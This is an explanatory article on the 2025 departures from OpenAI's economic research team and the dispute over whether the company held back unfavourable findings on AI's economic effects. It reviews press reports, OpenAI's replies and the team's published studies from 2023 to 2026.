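# The 2025 departures from OpenAI's economic research team and the dispute over research and advocacy

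## The economic research team and the people who left it

In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economist Tom Cunningham and at least one other person had left OpenAI's economic research team, partly because the company had grown reluctant to publish findings on the economic harm AI may do. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the team's work and that a company building AI should offer solutions as well as identify problems.

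The team studies how people use AI and how that use affects jobs, firms and the wider economy. Its work is closer to university research than to the pricing and forecasting that companies have long employed economists to do, and OpenAI publishes some of it. In a job advert titled *Economist*, online in July 2026, OpenAI sought people with a doctorate and a few years' experience who could run their own studies of wages, job search, productivity or growth and turn them into academic papers, technical reports and briefings. They would also draw out lessons for OpenAI's policy and product staff. The job offered $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity, which gives the researchers a stake in the company whose effects they study. The team therefore writes both for other economists and for its employer, and the dispute is about what happens when a finding suits one audience and not the other.

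### What the team can see

People outside OpenAI care about this small group because of its data. Outside economists can survey workers, count job advertisements or study payroll records, but only OpenAI can see what people across its whole user base type into ChatGPT. It can see which tasks they hand over, whether they are at work when they do it, and how their habits change as the models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its products reached more than one billion weekly users and more than two million businesses.

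The team's best-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, came out in September 2025 and drew on this kind of record. Its seven authors included Cunningham, the company's chief economist Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, and David Deming of Harvard. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), they found that people used the chatbot mainly for information, guidance and help with writing. Nobody outside OpenAI could have written the paper without the company's consent, and if OpenAI decides against a study of the logs, no university can simply take it up.

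OpenAI does work with some outside researchers. It lists three professors who work on the team part-time as "economists in residence" and three doctoral students as visiting researchers. The first cohort of its Economic Research Exchange programme has fourteen outside researchers or groups, including Edward Miguel of Berkeley and Anders Humlum of Chicago. The company describes their work as independent, although it selected them and its own economists support the projects.

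### From policy research to a chief economist

The economists started out in the policy research group that Miles Brundage ran, as a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin. Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for "AGI readiness". In that last role he advised the executives and the board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, or artificial general intelligence, the industry's loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. His teams started OpenAI's programme of outside testers and wrote its first "system cards", the documents released with a model that describe its risks and tests.

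That arrangement ended in October 2024. OpenAI named Chatterji its first chief economist on October 22, and Brundage announced the next day that he was leaving. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the economists would move under Chatterji and that the rest of his AGI Readiness team would be split among other groups.

He gave three reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. One was that he had no time for research he thought important, some of which he believed would have more impact if he did it outside the industry. As part of this reason, he said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him: "for me the constraints have become too much." Another was that he wanted to be less biased, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies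 with a financial stake in them. The third was that he had already done much of what he came to OpenAI to do.

Later accounts made Brundage's criticism sound harsher than it was. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that Brundage said the company placed increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. A year later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* described him as an earlier employee who had found the company's review too harsh. Neither account mentioned that Brundage wrote in the same passage that some publishing constraints are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules. He had not always agreed with the company's stance on pre-publication review (an employer's check of a study before release, with power to delay, change or stop it).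 But he gave no example of a study that OpenAI had blocked, and he did not say that the reviewers disliked bad news about jobs.

His post still bears on the later dispute because the economists belonged to his team until shortly before he left, and the economic impact of AI was one of six subjects he wanted to work on next. He was describing conditions before Chatterji took over, so the new chief economist cannot have caused whatever burden of review Brundage felt. Meyer also recalled an older quarrel, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

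Meyer also guessed that losing the economists may have finally led Brundage to leave, after he had already lost some of his near-term policy research to other executives. Brundage had not answered Meyer's questions, and he did not give this reason in his post. The parting appeared friendly. A spokesperson praised his plans, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

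### Chatterji, Lehane and the reporting line

Chatterji came from Duke University, where he is a professor of business and public policy, and had held government posts under Democratic presidents. He was a senior economist on Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Under Joe Biden he was chief economist of the Commerce Department and then, at the White House, coordinated the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. He was also an established researcher, with more than thirty peer-reviewed articles.

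His job had mixed aims from the start. OpenAI (2024) announced that he would lead research into how AI affects growth and "job creation", longer-term labour market trends, and ways to help workers "harness the benefits" of the technology. It hoped the work would help policymakers get the most out of AI and prepare for the "challenges" of adopting it, and expected it to help OpenAI serve its developers and business customers. The announcement did not mention job loss. One should not read too much into the wording of a press release, but both a researcher who joined to measure harm and a manager who wanted good news for customers could have found support in it.

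Chris Lehane, the other executive in the story, worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Gizmodo noted his reputation as a "master of disaster", an expert in damage control. He joined OpenAI in April 2024, according to *AI Politics 13*, Saunders's newsletter post about a New York Times article by the journalist Jasmine Sun. By that October he was vice president of global affairs, the department for policy, lobbying and political strategy, and he later became its chief. His work is openly political. In November 2026, Politico published a memo in which Lehane used his own polling to advise presidential candidates on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. In the memo, he compared backing a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

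WIRED's sources said that Chatterji reported to Lehane. If so, the economists answered, through an academic, to an executive whose job is to win political arguments for the company and who had a professional interest in how their results would be received in Washington. This does not show that Lehane changed anyone's paper. According to Saunders, the anonymous sources in Sun's 2026 article said that Lehane had stopped or sidelined several research projects.

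Lehane also ran OpenAI's communications team for most of 2026, after its chief communications officer left in January and until the company found a successor, Jill Hazelbaker of Uber. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hazelbaker would start in early December and answer to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Lehane will no longer run communications under this arrangement, but its effect on the economists is unclear.

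Both men kept their posts well after the dispute. Chatterji was still chief economist on 30 June 2026, when PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears* covered his talk at a European Central Bank forum, and Lehane was still chief global affairs officer that November. It is less clear whether Chatterji still reports to Lehane. OpenAI listed its July 2026 advert for an economist under Finance, which might mean the team had a new boss or only that the job is on the finance department's budget. Three months earlier, the company had published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a study that sorts 921 occupations by how AI may change them, under Global Affairs, the heading it also used for Chatterji's appointment in 2024. Website headings describe a publication's subject and need not follow the organisation chart, so neither clue settles the question. The best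 evidence is still the account WIRED's sources gave in December 2025, which is now a year old.

### Who left, and when

Cunningham is an economist with a doctorate from the London School of Economics who has spent most of his career at technology companies. He was an assistant professor in Stockholm, then worked at Facebook from 2015 to 2020 and later at Twitter, on experiments, advertising and content moderation. According to his résumé, he joined OpenAI's data science staff in 2023 and moved to economic research in 2024. He dates his work on AI's economic effects from the middle of that year, a few months before the handover, so he probably knew the team both as part of Brundage's group and under Chatterji.

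Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, after *How People Use ChatGPT* came out, and joined METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to his staff profile, he works on the methods behind such measurements and on models of AI that improves itself. This work is not closely related to labour economics, though his résumé still lists his field at METR as "AI capabilities & economics".

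Most of what is known about why Cunningham left is second-hand. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays WIRED's account that he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing and wrote an internal farewell message about a tension between research and advocacy. Advocacy here means work chosen or presented to advance an organisation's interests, even when each statement in it is true. Cunningham has said much less in public. In notes dated 19 September 2025, he explained what drew him to METR's work but put off explaining why he had left OpenAI. His résumé and METR's profile of him list employers and subjects but give no reason for his departure. On the front page of his website, which lists talks up to December 2025, he calls himself "ex-OpenAI" without explaining why he left.

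The gap is reason for a little caution. A person can be both frustrated with one employer and attracted by the next, and Cunningham's own notes mention only the attraction. The evidence for the frustration is a message he wrote for colleagues, which became public through people WIRED did not name. It is decent evidence of what he thought at the time, perhaps better than a statement drafted for the press would have been, but it gives little detail, and he has not provided more.

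Even less has been reported about the second person. WIRED gave no name or job title, and no date beyond "recent months". Gizmodo wrote that at least two employees had reportedly quit, and eWeek that at least two staffers had departed. But WIRED wrote only of departures from the economic research team, and Cunningham was the only one it described as having left the company "entirely". The other person may have resigned too, or may have moved to a different team at OpenAI. A transfer would be a weaker protest than a resignation, and would leave Cunningham as the only person known to have left OpenAI over the matter.

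Zoë Hitzig, another author of the ChatGPT paper, resigned on 9 February 2026, two months after WIRED's report. She had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She announced her resignation in a guest essay about advertising for the New York Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), Hitzig accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertisements bring in money, and she did not think them bad in themselves. But OpenAI's decision to put them into ChatGPT made her doubt that it still wanted to deal with some of the larger problems AI poses for society. Cunningham's colleagues might well have recognised her worry about commercial pressure, but her stated reasons for leaving were the advertisements and the direction of the company, so she does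 not belong among those who left over unpublished economic research.

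## What the critics alleged and how OpenAI answered

The case against OpenAI rests on Maxwell Zeff's WIRED report of 9 December 2025 and Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay of 30 April 2026. Both writers relied on anonymous sources, so it matters how many people supported each claim and what they could have known.

### A reluctance to publish bad news

Zeff's main claim came from four anonymous sources, who told him that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. Two sources went further, saying that over the previous year the company had come to favour positive findings over work on the downsides. An outside economist who had once worked with OpenAI, also unnamed, said the company increasingly published work that made its own technology look good. As an outsider,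 the economist could judge the trend in OpenAI's published work but was poorly placed to know what research it had withheld.

The critics described selective publication, which means releasing some completed or planned studies and holding back others according to what they show. None of them accused OpenAI of faking a result. The charge can be true even if every paper a company publishes is accurate, so the best witnesses are people who have seen the unpublished work. They have reasons to stay anonymous. Many of the 18 people Lapowsky interviewed for *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Lehane for the news site Transformer, withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Still, WIRED's sources described a general pullback and did not identify a particular study that OpenAI had blocked, which left the company with little to rebut.

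Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company had hired its first chief economist the year before and had since widened the scope of its economic research. The hiring is documented. His answer does not contradict the charge, because a team can study more subjects and still release fewer unwelcome results.

The economic research team itself later gave a fuller defence in *The “How” and “Why”*, an OpenAI post that was online by August 2026 and explained how the team picks its subjects. The team listed layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the things it measures, and said it wanted to show where AI "may create disruption" as well as opportunity. It said its role was to "measure and inform, but not overclaim".

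That last principle offers the best innocent explanation for what Zeff's sources saw. Estimates of job losses from such a new technology are uncertain, and a headline number from OpenAI would be widely repeated, so a careful research manager might withhold one for reasons unrelated to public relations. But estimates of productivity gains are uncertain too. Caution would explain why a team published less of everything, whereas two of WIRED's sources alleged that the company had become more selective about publishing bad news in particular.

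### Research or advocacy

Cunningham's farewell message is the most quoted part of the WIRED report, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen it in full. According to Zeff's sources, he wrote that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. The sources were paraphrasing, so the phrase may not be his. He declined to comment to WIRED and later to Lapowsky.

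Even taken at face value, the message is a more measured complaint than its fame suggests. A team that feels such a tension is still doing some real analysis, and Cunningham left in the same month that OpenAI published a large study with his name on it. He was apparently worried about where the team was heading, and people who quit over a trend often leave before it reaches its worst point, if it ever does.

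After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to staff in a Slack message that WIRED obtained. He wrote that he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects. In the passage Landymore reproduced in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Kwon argued that OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and the leading one, because it puts AI into the world. He said people therefore expect it "to take agency for the outcomes", and that it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

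This is a serious argument, because a company that profits from a technology owes the public more than a description of the damage. A university economist who finds that chatbots are displacing bookkeepers has done her job once she publishes. If OpenAI publishes the same finding, reporters and senators will ask what the company plans to do about it, and "further research is needed" will sound indifferent.

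The argument supports extra work after a finding, though, not a delay in the finding itself. Governments, unions or rival companies might well think of a remedy sooner if they had the numbers. In the words WIRED published, Kwon did not say that research should wait. His record also gives some reason to take him at his word about hard subjects. In September 2024, while OpenAI was fighting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, a group of its employees backed an open letter supporting the bill. Lapowsky reports that Kwon sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to. However, it is easier for a company to let employees disagree in their own names than to publish an awkward study under its own.

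When Lapowsky put the charge to OpenAI, Liz Bourgeois, another spokesperson, defended the economists' "rigorous analysis" and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Chatterji. If so, that counts in Lehane's favour, because someone who wanted a compliant research team could have found an easier candidate than a professor with a long list of peer-reviewed papers. But an advocate also gains from having a respected economist on staff, so the hire fits either reading of his motives.

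Bourgeois added that OpenAI relies on "technical input in forming our policy positions", which describes researchers influencing the policy staff. The complaint was that the policy staff influenced the research, and to that she offered only her general defence of the team's work. A former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence had played a part in some departures of safety-focused staff, but did not mention the economists.

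### Five subjects that slipped down the list

In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), Sun wrote that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" projects that could produce unflattering results. Unlike the WIRED report, her essay listed the subjects: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, how ChatGPT guides people's career decisions, and the long-run economy. She reported that Lehane preferred to talk about concrete benefits, such as the jobs and economic growth that OpenAI's data centres would bring.

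Given that message, it makes sense that a political strategist would rather not read about the topics on the list. A study of environmental impact would count the electricity and water used by the same data centres. Studies of who uses ChatGPT could show that the benefits were going to people who were already well off. Research on career advice might find that the chatbot gave young people bad advice, or good advice for getting into jobs that AI was about to change. A long-run forecast might include alarming figures.

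Sun attributed the list to "multiple sources" without saying how many. She wrote in a later newsletter, *notes on AI, labor, and China*, that the essay had taken two and a half months and more than fifty interviews, but most of it concerns AI and work in general, and only a few of those people could have known about OpenAI's research plans. She quotes two former OpenAI employees by name, Steven Adler, who worked on safety, and Zoë Hitzig, but only on other matters. No named source makes the claim about the studies. Some of her sources may also have been Zeff's, so the essay can't be treated as fully independent confirmation of the WIRED report.

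Sun's verb, "deprioritise", is also vague, perhaps because her sources were. A manager can deprioritise a project by refusing to start it, reassigning its staff, or leaving a finished draft unpublished. Managers routinely refuse to start projects, but leaving a finished draft unpublished would be close to suppression. Sun does not specify which of these happened to any of the five.

Lehane told Sun on the record in March that he wanted the economists to "inform smart public-policy making" and not to do "niche" academic work. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. Sun described the economists as part of OpenAI's global affairs team, which fits the reporting line WIRED's sources had reported.

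His strongest argument is the usual one about managing a small team. No group can study everything, a company has no duty to do a university's job, and a study that nobody in government can use is a poor use of scarce staff. The argument is quite good when applied to long-run forecasting. Saunders, who otherwise criticizes OpenAI severely, concedes that such forecasts about a three-year-old technology are premature and that reasonable researchers could disagree about attempting them.

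The other four subjects are hard to describe as theoretical. Whoever designs a training programme needs to know whether women or rural workers are being left out. Saunders points out that legislators in five states, including California and Ohio, had passed bills on who bears the costs of data centres using only public evidence, because the companies' own figures were not available. What ChatGPT tells a nineteen-year-old about choosing a career is also a practical question, and one that economists could study with OpenAI's data. Lehane's distinction explains a preference for useful research, but it does not explain why these useful questions were passed over. Saunders also noticed that Lehane did not deny that they had been.

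OpenAI has since invited outside researchers to work on some of them. On 8 June 2026, less than six weeks after the essay, OpenAI (2026) requested proposals for its Economic Research Exchange on who is not benefiting from AI and why, how exposure to AI changes students' career preparation, and in which occupations workers are actually being displaced. Those questions are close to three of Sun's five subjects. OpenAI's list, which it said was not exhaustive, does not include the environment, and the twelve-month limit on projects leaves little room for studying the long run.

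The offer included a $25,000 grant for the lead researchers, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data. Researchers control the design and analysis but must pass an OpenAI review before publishing. OpenAI did not present the programme as a reply to anyone, and the timing alone does not show that it was one. Still, OpenAI probably would not have advertised for people to study these subjects if it were determined to keep them out of sight.

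### Waiting for a solution

The most damaging claim in Sun's essay comes from an anonymous employee who had worked with Lehane. The employee said that whenever someone wrote a paper on a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would reply that OpenAI should publish nothing about a problem "until we have a solution for it". This is one person's recollection, though of a habit rather than a single remark. It goes further than anything Zeff's sources described, because it implies that OpenAI had to have a solution to a problem before it could publish research on it.

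Bourgeois had already given Lapowsky a gentler account of Lehane's thinking. She said he believes that pointing out challenges is not enough for a company that builds these systems, and that OpenAI needs to be "both first to truth and come with solutions". Being first to the truth sometimes requires publishing a finding before anyone knows what to do about it, which the rule the employee described would forbid. Lehane may have said both things at different times, or the employee may have heard a demand for solutions as a ban on releasing anything without them.

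OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed many solutions. It appeared on 6 April, about seven months after Cunningham left. According to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, the global affairs team wrote the 13-page paper. OpenAI said in its newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, that policy and research staff had developed the ideas together.

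Eleven of the twenty ideas concern the economy, and the other nine concern safety and oversight. The economic ideas include creating a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, shifting taxation towards capital, letting workers keep their benefits when they change jobs, and turning productivity gains into higher pay or shorter hours. Sun called many of them "radically progressive". She also noted that others, such as expanding the electricity grid faster and a "right to AI", suit OpenAI's business.

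OpenAI proposed a safety net that would expand automatically, with cash, training and wage insurance, once disruption from AI passed a set threshold. Someone would have to measure the disruption before the help went out, so at least this solution requires research into the problem first.

Several outsiders thought the paper deserved credit. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was right to say governments had fallen behind, but warned that the conversation should not end with the company that started it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, called the paper a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reports.

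Critics commonly objected that nothing in the paper committed OpenAI to anything. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, had heard most of the ideas in the Senate's own AI sessions in 2023 and 2024, and thought the paper lacked the mechanisms to carry them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was harsher. He wrote that since changes this large will not happen by themselves, the paper amounted to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

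OpenAI had described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked others to improve them. It offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in computing credits for further work, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses. But when Sun asked which legislation the company supported, a spokesperson declined to give examples and said only that OpenAI had talked to members of Congress and the Trump administration about a public wealth fund, among other ideas. Google had endorsed fifteen bills on AI and the workforce, while Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had not yet published an economic programme.

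OpenAI's critics also looked at its executives' political donations. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose largest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had by then spent more than $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores had sponsored an AI safety law and released a plan, similar to OpenAI's own proposal, to tax AI and use the money for direct payments to Americans. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but they make it harder to read the paper as a plan that OpenAI's leaders intend to fight for. OpenAI referred Lapowsky's questions about the committee to the committee itself.

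The paper's looseness raises another problem for the solutions-first approach, because it is unclear what counts as a solution. If exploratory ideas count, OpenAI has had a solution for job losses since 2021, when Altman proposed taxing land and the shares of AI companies to support people whose work lost its value. OpenAI could have published studies of displacement alongside that proposal. If only a worked-out policy counts, OpenAI still had none in the spring of 2026.

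### What OpenAI denied

The claims grew stronger as other writers repeated them. WIRED had reported a growing tension between analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". In Futurism, Landymore wrote that the team was acting like a "propaganda arm" and spoke of censorship, under a headline about hiding the truth. Gizmodo left out the tension and reported that Cunningham had written that the team was already "pretty much functioning as" the advocacy arm. Saunders changed Sun's "appeared to deprioritize" to "killed or sidelined" and treated the five subjects as studies that OpenAI had built up and then abandoned, which Sun did not report.

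In its published replies, OpenAI did not deny holding research back. Kwon rejected the idea that the company should avoid hard subjects, and both spokespeople defended the quality of the team's analysis, but the better-sourced reports had not quite made those accusations. Their central charge was that unwelcome findings were harder to get published. On that point, Kwon, Bourgeois and Lehane defended the company's choice of priorities, saying it preferred to build and offer solutions and to study things policymakers can use.

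Bourgeois would not discuss individual departures, which is normal for an employer and fair to the people concerned. But nobody at OpenAI has said publicly whether the company ever held back a finished study, who makes the final decision on releasing one, or what became of the five subjects on Sun's list. The company could have answered all three questions without naming any employee, though it may have told journalists more than they printed.

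## What OpenAI published before and after the departures

If OpenAI had become more selective about publishing bad news, its later economic studies should look more favorable to the company than its earlier ones. March 2023 is the natural starting point for comparison, since OpenAI had no chief economist then and Lehane had not yet joined.

### The exposure paper of 2023

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) examined how much American work could be sped up by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, which spread through a whole economy. Pamela Mishkin, who ran the economists under Brundage, was one of the paper's four authors.

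The researchers used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took without making the result worse. Some tasks met that test with a chatbot alone, while others would need extra software built on top of the model. Human annotators and GPT-4 each labelled the work. The main measure gave half weight to tasks that needed extra software, so if a job had ten equally important tasks, two exposed to the chatbot alone and four needing extra software, its exposure was (2 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 40%.

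By this measure, about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. A chatbot alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, or between 47% and 56% with extra software. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when any of this would happen, or whether AI would help the workers or replace them. Their figures describe what people expected of AI in early 2023. The researchers also acknowledged that their annotators knew language models better than they knew the occupations, and that barbers scored surprisingly high on exposure.

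The paper was good advertising for OpenAI, since it suggested that the company's technology could affect half of all tasks. OpenAI published it even though it also gave newspapers an alarming number. The paper estimated what AI might do and did not report that ChatGPT had hurt anyone, which is the kind of finding a company would find hardest to release.

### September 2025

The ChatGPT study that appeared in the month Cunningham left was partly Chatterji's idea. According to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), David Deming was presenting his research at OpenAI that spring when Chatterji proposed a joint study using the company's data. The researchers wanted to know who used ChatGPT and what for. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, they analysed 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. The messages came from logged-in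 adults on consumer plans between May 2024 and July 2025.

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify messages by topic, purpose and whether they were for work. No researcher read the messages, but the team compared GPT-5's classifications with human judgements on a public collection of chats. The paper found that work messages had grown steadily but non-work messages had grown faster, rising from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Computer programming made up only a small share.

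These results were not especially flattering to OpenAI, which was selling ChatGPT to businesses as a way to get more done. Its own economists had found that people mostly used the consumer version for other things. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that the findings were "not a very good story for those predicting huge productivity gains". The results were more comforting about jobs, and Deming said they made him more sceptical that AI was replacing entry-level workers. I would not rely on them for that, because chat histories don't show when an employer decides not to hire a junior analyst.

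The study also complicates Sun's report that Lehane's team set aside work on the gender gap. OpenAI featured the gap prominently in *How people are using ChatGPT*, the announcement that accompanied the paper. Among users whose first names were typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Names are a rough guide to gender, as Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) pointed out, but the change is large.

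So OpenAI published on the subject at least once, when the findings were favorable. Sun's sources may have overstated their case, or they may have meant later work, perhaps on whether women and men use ChatGPT equally often or for equally valuable tasks, which cannot be determined from a count of users.

In its announcement, OpenAI went further than the paper, writing that wider use supported its belief that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right". A narrower gender gap does not establish such a right, and the company was by then promoting a "right to AI" as policy.

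The same idea appears throughout OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025), a policy paper from the same month. The paper openly advocated for a new OpenAI jobs platform and a plan to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. OpenAI cited evidence that employers wanted AI skills, that data centres would create construction jobs, and that an AI assistant had helped customer support agents resolve 14% more issues an hour. On software engineering, OpenAI wrote that "we follow the data" and that the data showed AI helping developers, not replacing them.

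A footnote to that passage cited a Stanford study of payroll records, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% in relative terms since late 2022. OpenAI called this "important early evidence" and said it was reviewing the methods. It deserves some credit for citing the study, but a reader who skipped the footnotes would have come away with a much more optimistic view. Companies often publish papers like this, which isn't dishonest as long as readers know what they are reading. The paper doesn't show that anyone pressured OpenAI's economists.

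### An hour a day

On 8 December 2025, the day before the WIRED report, OpenAI published *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), a study of its business customers with a foreword by Chatterji. The study combined usage records with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms. Users said ChatGPT saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it, and three quarters of workers said AI had made their work faster or better. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) noted that the survey arrived amid "lingering skepticism" about AI's economic benefits, and The Decoder said the study painted a rosy picture.

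Estimates like these are weak evidence of productivity. Workers have to guess how long the same task would have taken without ChatGPT, and people are not good at this. They may forget the time they spent checking the answer, or count time saved on a document that nobody needed. They also worked at companies that had already chosen to pay for the product. A stronger study would give the tool to randomly chosen workers and compare how much good work they and the other workers finished.

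OpenAI also reported that people who said they saved more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits (its unit of paid usage) as those who said they saved none. It presented this as a sign that heavier use brings bigger gains. The pattern could equally arise because people whose jobs suit AI both use it more and save more time.

Even if workers do save an hour a day, we can't infer from that what happens to jobs. Suppose ten people who work eight hours a day each save one hour. Their employer could use the ten spare hours to do more work or to manage with one person fewer, and the survey result would be the same either way.

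One of the report's case studies covers Intercom, which sells an AI agent for customer service. Intercom said the agent's phone version resolved 53% of calls without a human. OpenAI noted that a call handled by a person typically costs at least $5 to $20 and that the agent was saving Intercom's customers hundreds of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI did not report what happened to the people who used to take those calls, which is an obvious question for an economist but perhaps not for someone writing marketing material for business customers.

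Three months before its enterprise report, OpenAI had advised employers in a policy paper not to report "hours 'saved' alone". The report included other measures, but minutes saved were among its headline findings.

### The jobs that may go

The April 2026 study *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) is the best evidence against the charge. Richmond asked which American jobs AI might change first. He considered exposure alone a poor guide, so he added two tests to the exposure labels from Eloundou and colleagues.

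The first test was whether a person must still do the job. A nurse has to be at the bedside, the law usually requires a court reporter to certify the transcript, and a teacher's work depends partly on a relationship with the pupils. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 sorted the occupations on this test.

The second was how much more of a service people would buy if it became cheaper. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% price cut leads customers to buy 15% more, the elasticity is −1.5. It matters because AI can make each worker more productive without reducing the number of workers if demand grows enough. If each bookkeeper could handle 10% more accounts and prices fell by 10%, clients would have to buy about 10% more bookkeeping for firms to need roughly as many bookkeepers as before.

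Combining the tests gave four groups:

| Group | Share of jobs | What the group has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too little new demand |
| Will reorganise | 24% | High exposure and a person still needed, but employment may fall |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, with enough new demand to support more work |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear near-term pressure in one direction |

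The first group alone covers about 27 million American jobs. The first two groups, where employment may fall, together hold 42% of jobs, while occupations that may grow hold 12%. A company determined to bury bad news is unlikely to have published these figures, even with Richmond's repeated warning that the categories are not forecasts of job losses.

Most of the elasticities, though, are estimates that OpenAI's own model produced from descriptions of each occupation, not measurements. They determine whether some heavily exposed jobs are classed as at risk or as jobs that may grow. The model's estimates put demand for software developers and graphic designers among the most responsive to price, which would help both occupations if correct. Richmond compared a few estimates with published research and found them largely consistent, but the model's range for teachers was −0.3 to −0.45, compared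 with −0.72 in a study of Wisconsin. He described the estimates as rough and no substitute for causal evidence.

The exposure labels were also three years old by then, and models had improved a lot. Richmond noted that AI could now do some tasks previously labeled as less exposed, such as training software users. If anything, this probably makes the 18% too low.

He then checked the groups against records of what people used ChatGPT for at work, and reported about three times as much use in the riskiest jobs as in those facing less immediate pressure. He took this as support for the framework, but I find it less convincing. Actual use covered 23.8% of working time in the high-risk group and 22.7% in the group expected to grow, so usage barely distinguishes the two. In all four groups, actual use was between about a fifth and a third of what was possible according to the exposure labels. People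 seem to use ChatGPT more where it can do more, which the old exposure measure would also have predicted.

The most reassuring figures were for unemployment. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points among people in the high-risk group and by 0.6 points among those in jobs facing less immediate change. If AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work, one would expect a larger rise in the high-risk group. But Richmond grouped unemployed people by their last job, which excluded graduates who had never had one, and they are similar to the people the Stanford economists were worried about.

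OpenAI published a European version in June. It has the same neutral title as the American report, but the web page introducing it was called *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity*.

### The rest of 2026

In July, Chin and Richmond reported in *Work at the Frontier* (2026) that 16.8% of work messages to ChatGPT involved tasks that normally belonged to another occupation, as when a salesperson asks for help with marketing. OpenAI introduced a second report, on whether workers made a habit of such tasks, in *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). The report drew on more than 1.5 million messages from American users and followed about 6,200 workers from April to July, according to *OpenAI最新研究* (2026) by 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. Tasks from other occupations that workers had already tried rose from 13.1% to 25.9% of their AI work activity.

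Part of that rise may be automatic, because the list of things a worker has tried can only get longer. The results do show workers gaining abilities, as OpenAI said, but they leave out the effect on people who already did that work for a living. If a shop owner now designs her own posters, she may have stopped paying a designer, and a study of her messages would not show the designer's lost income.

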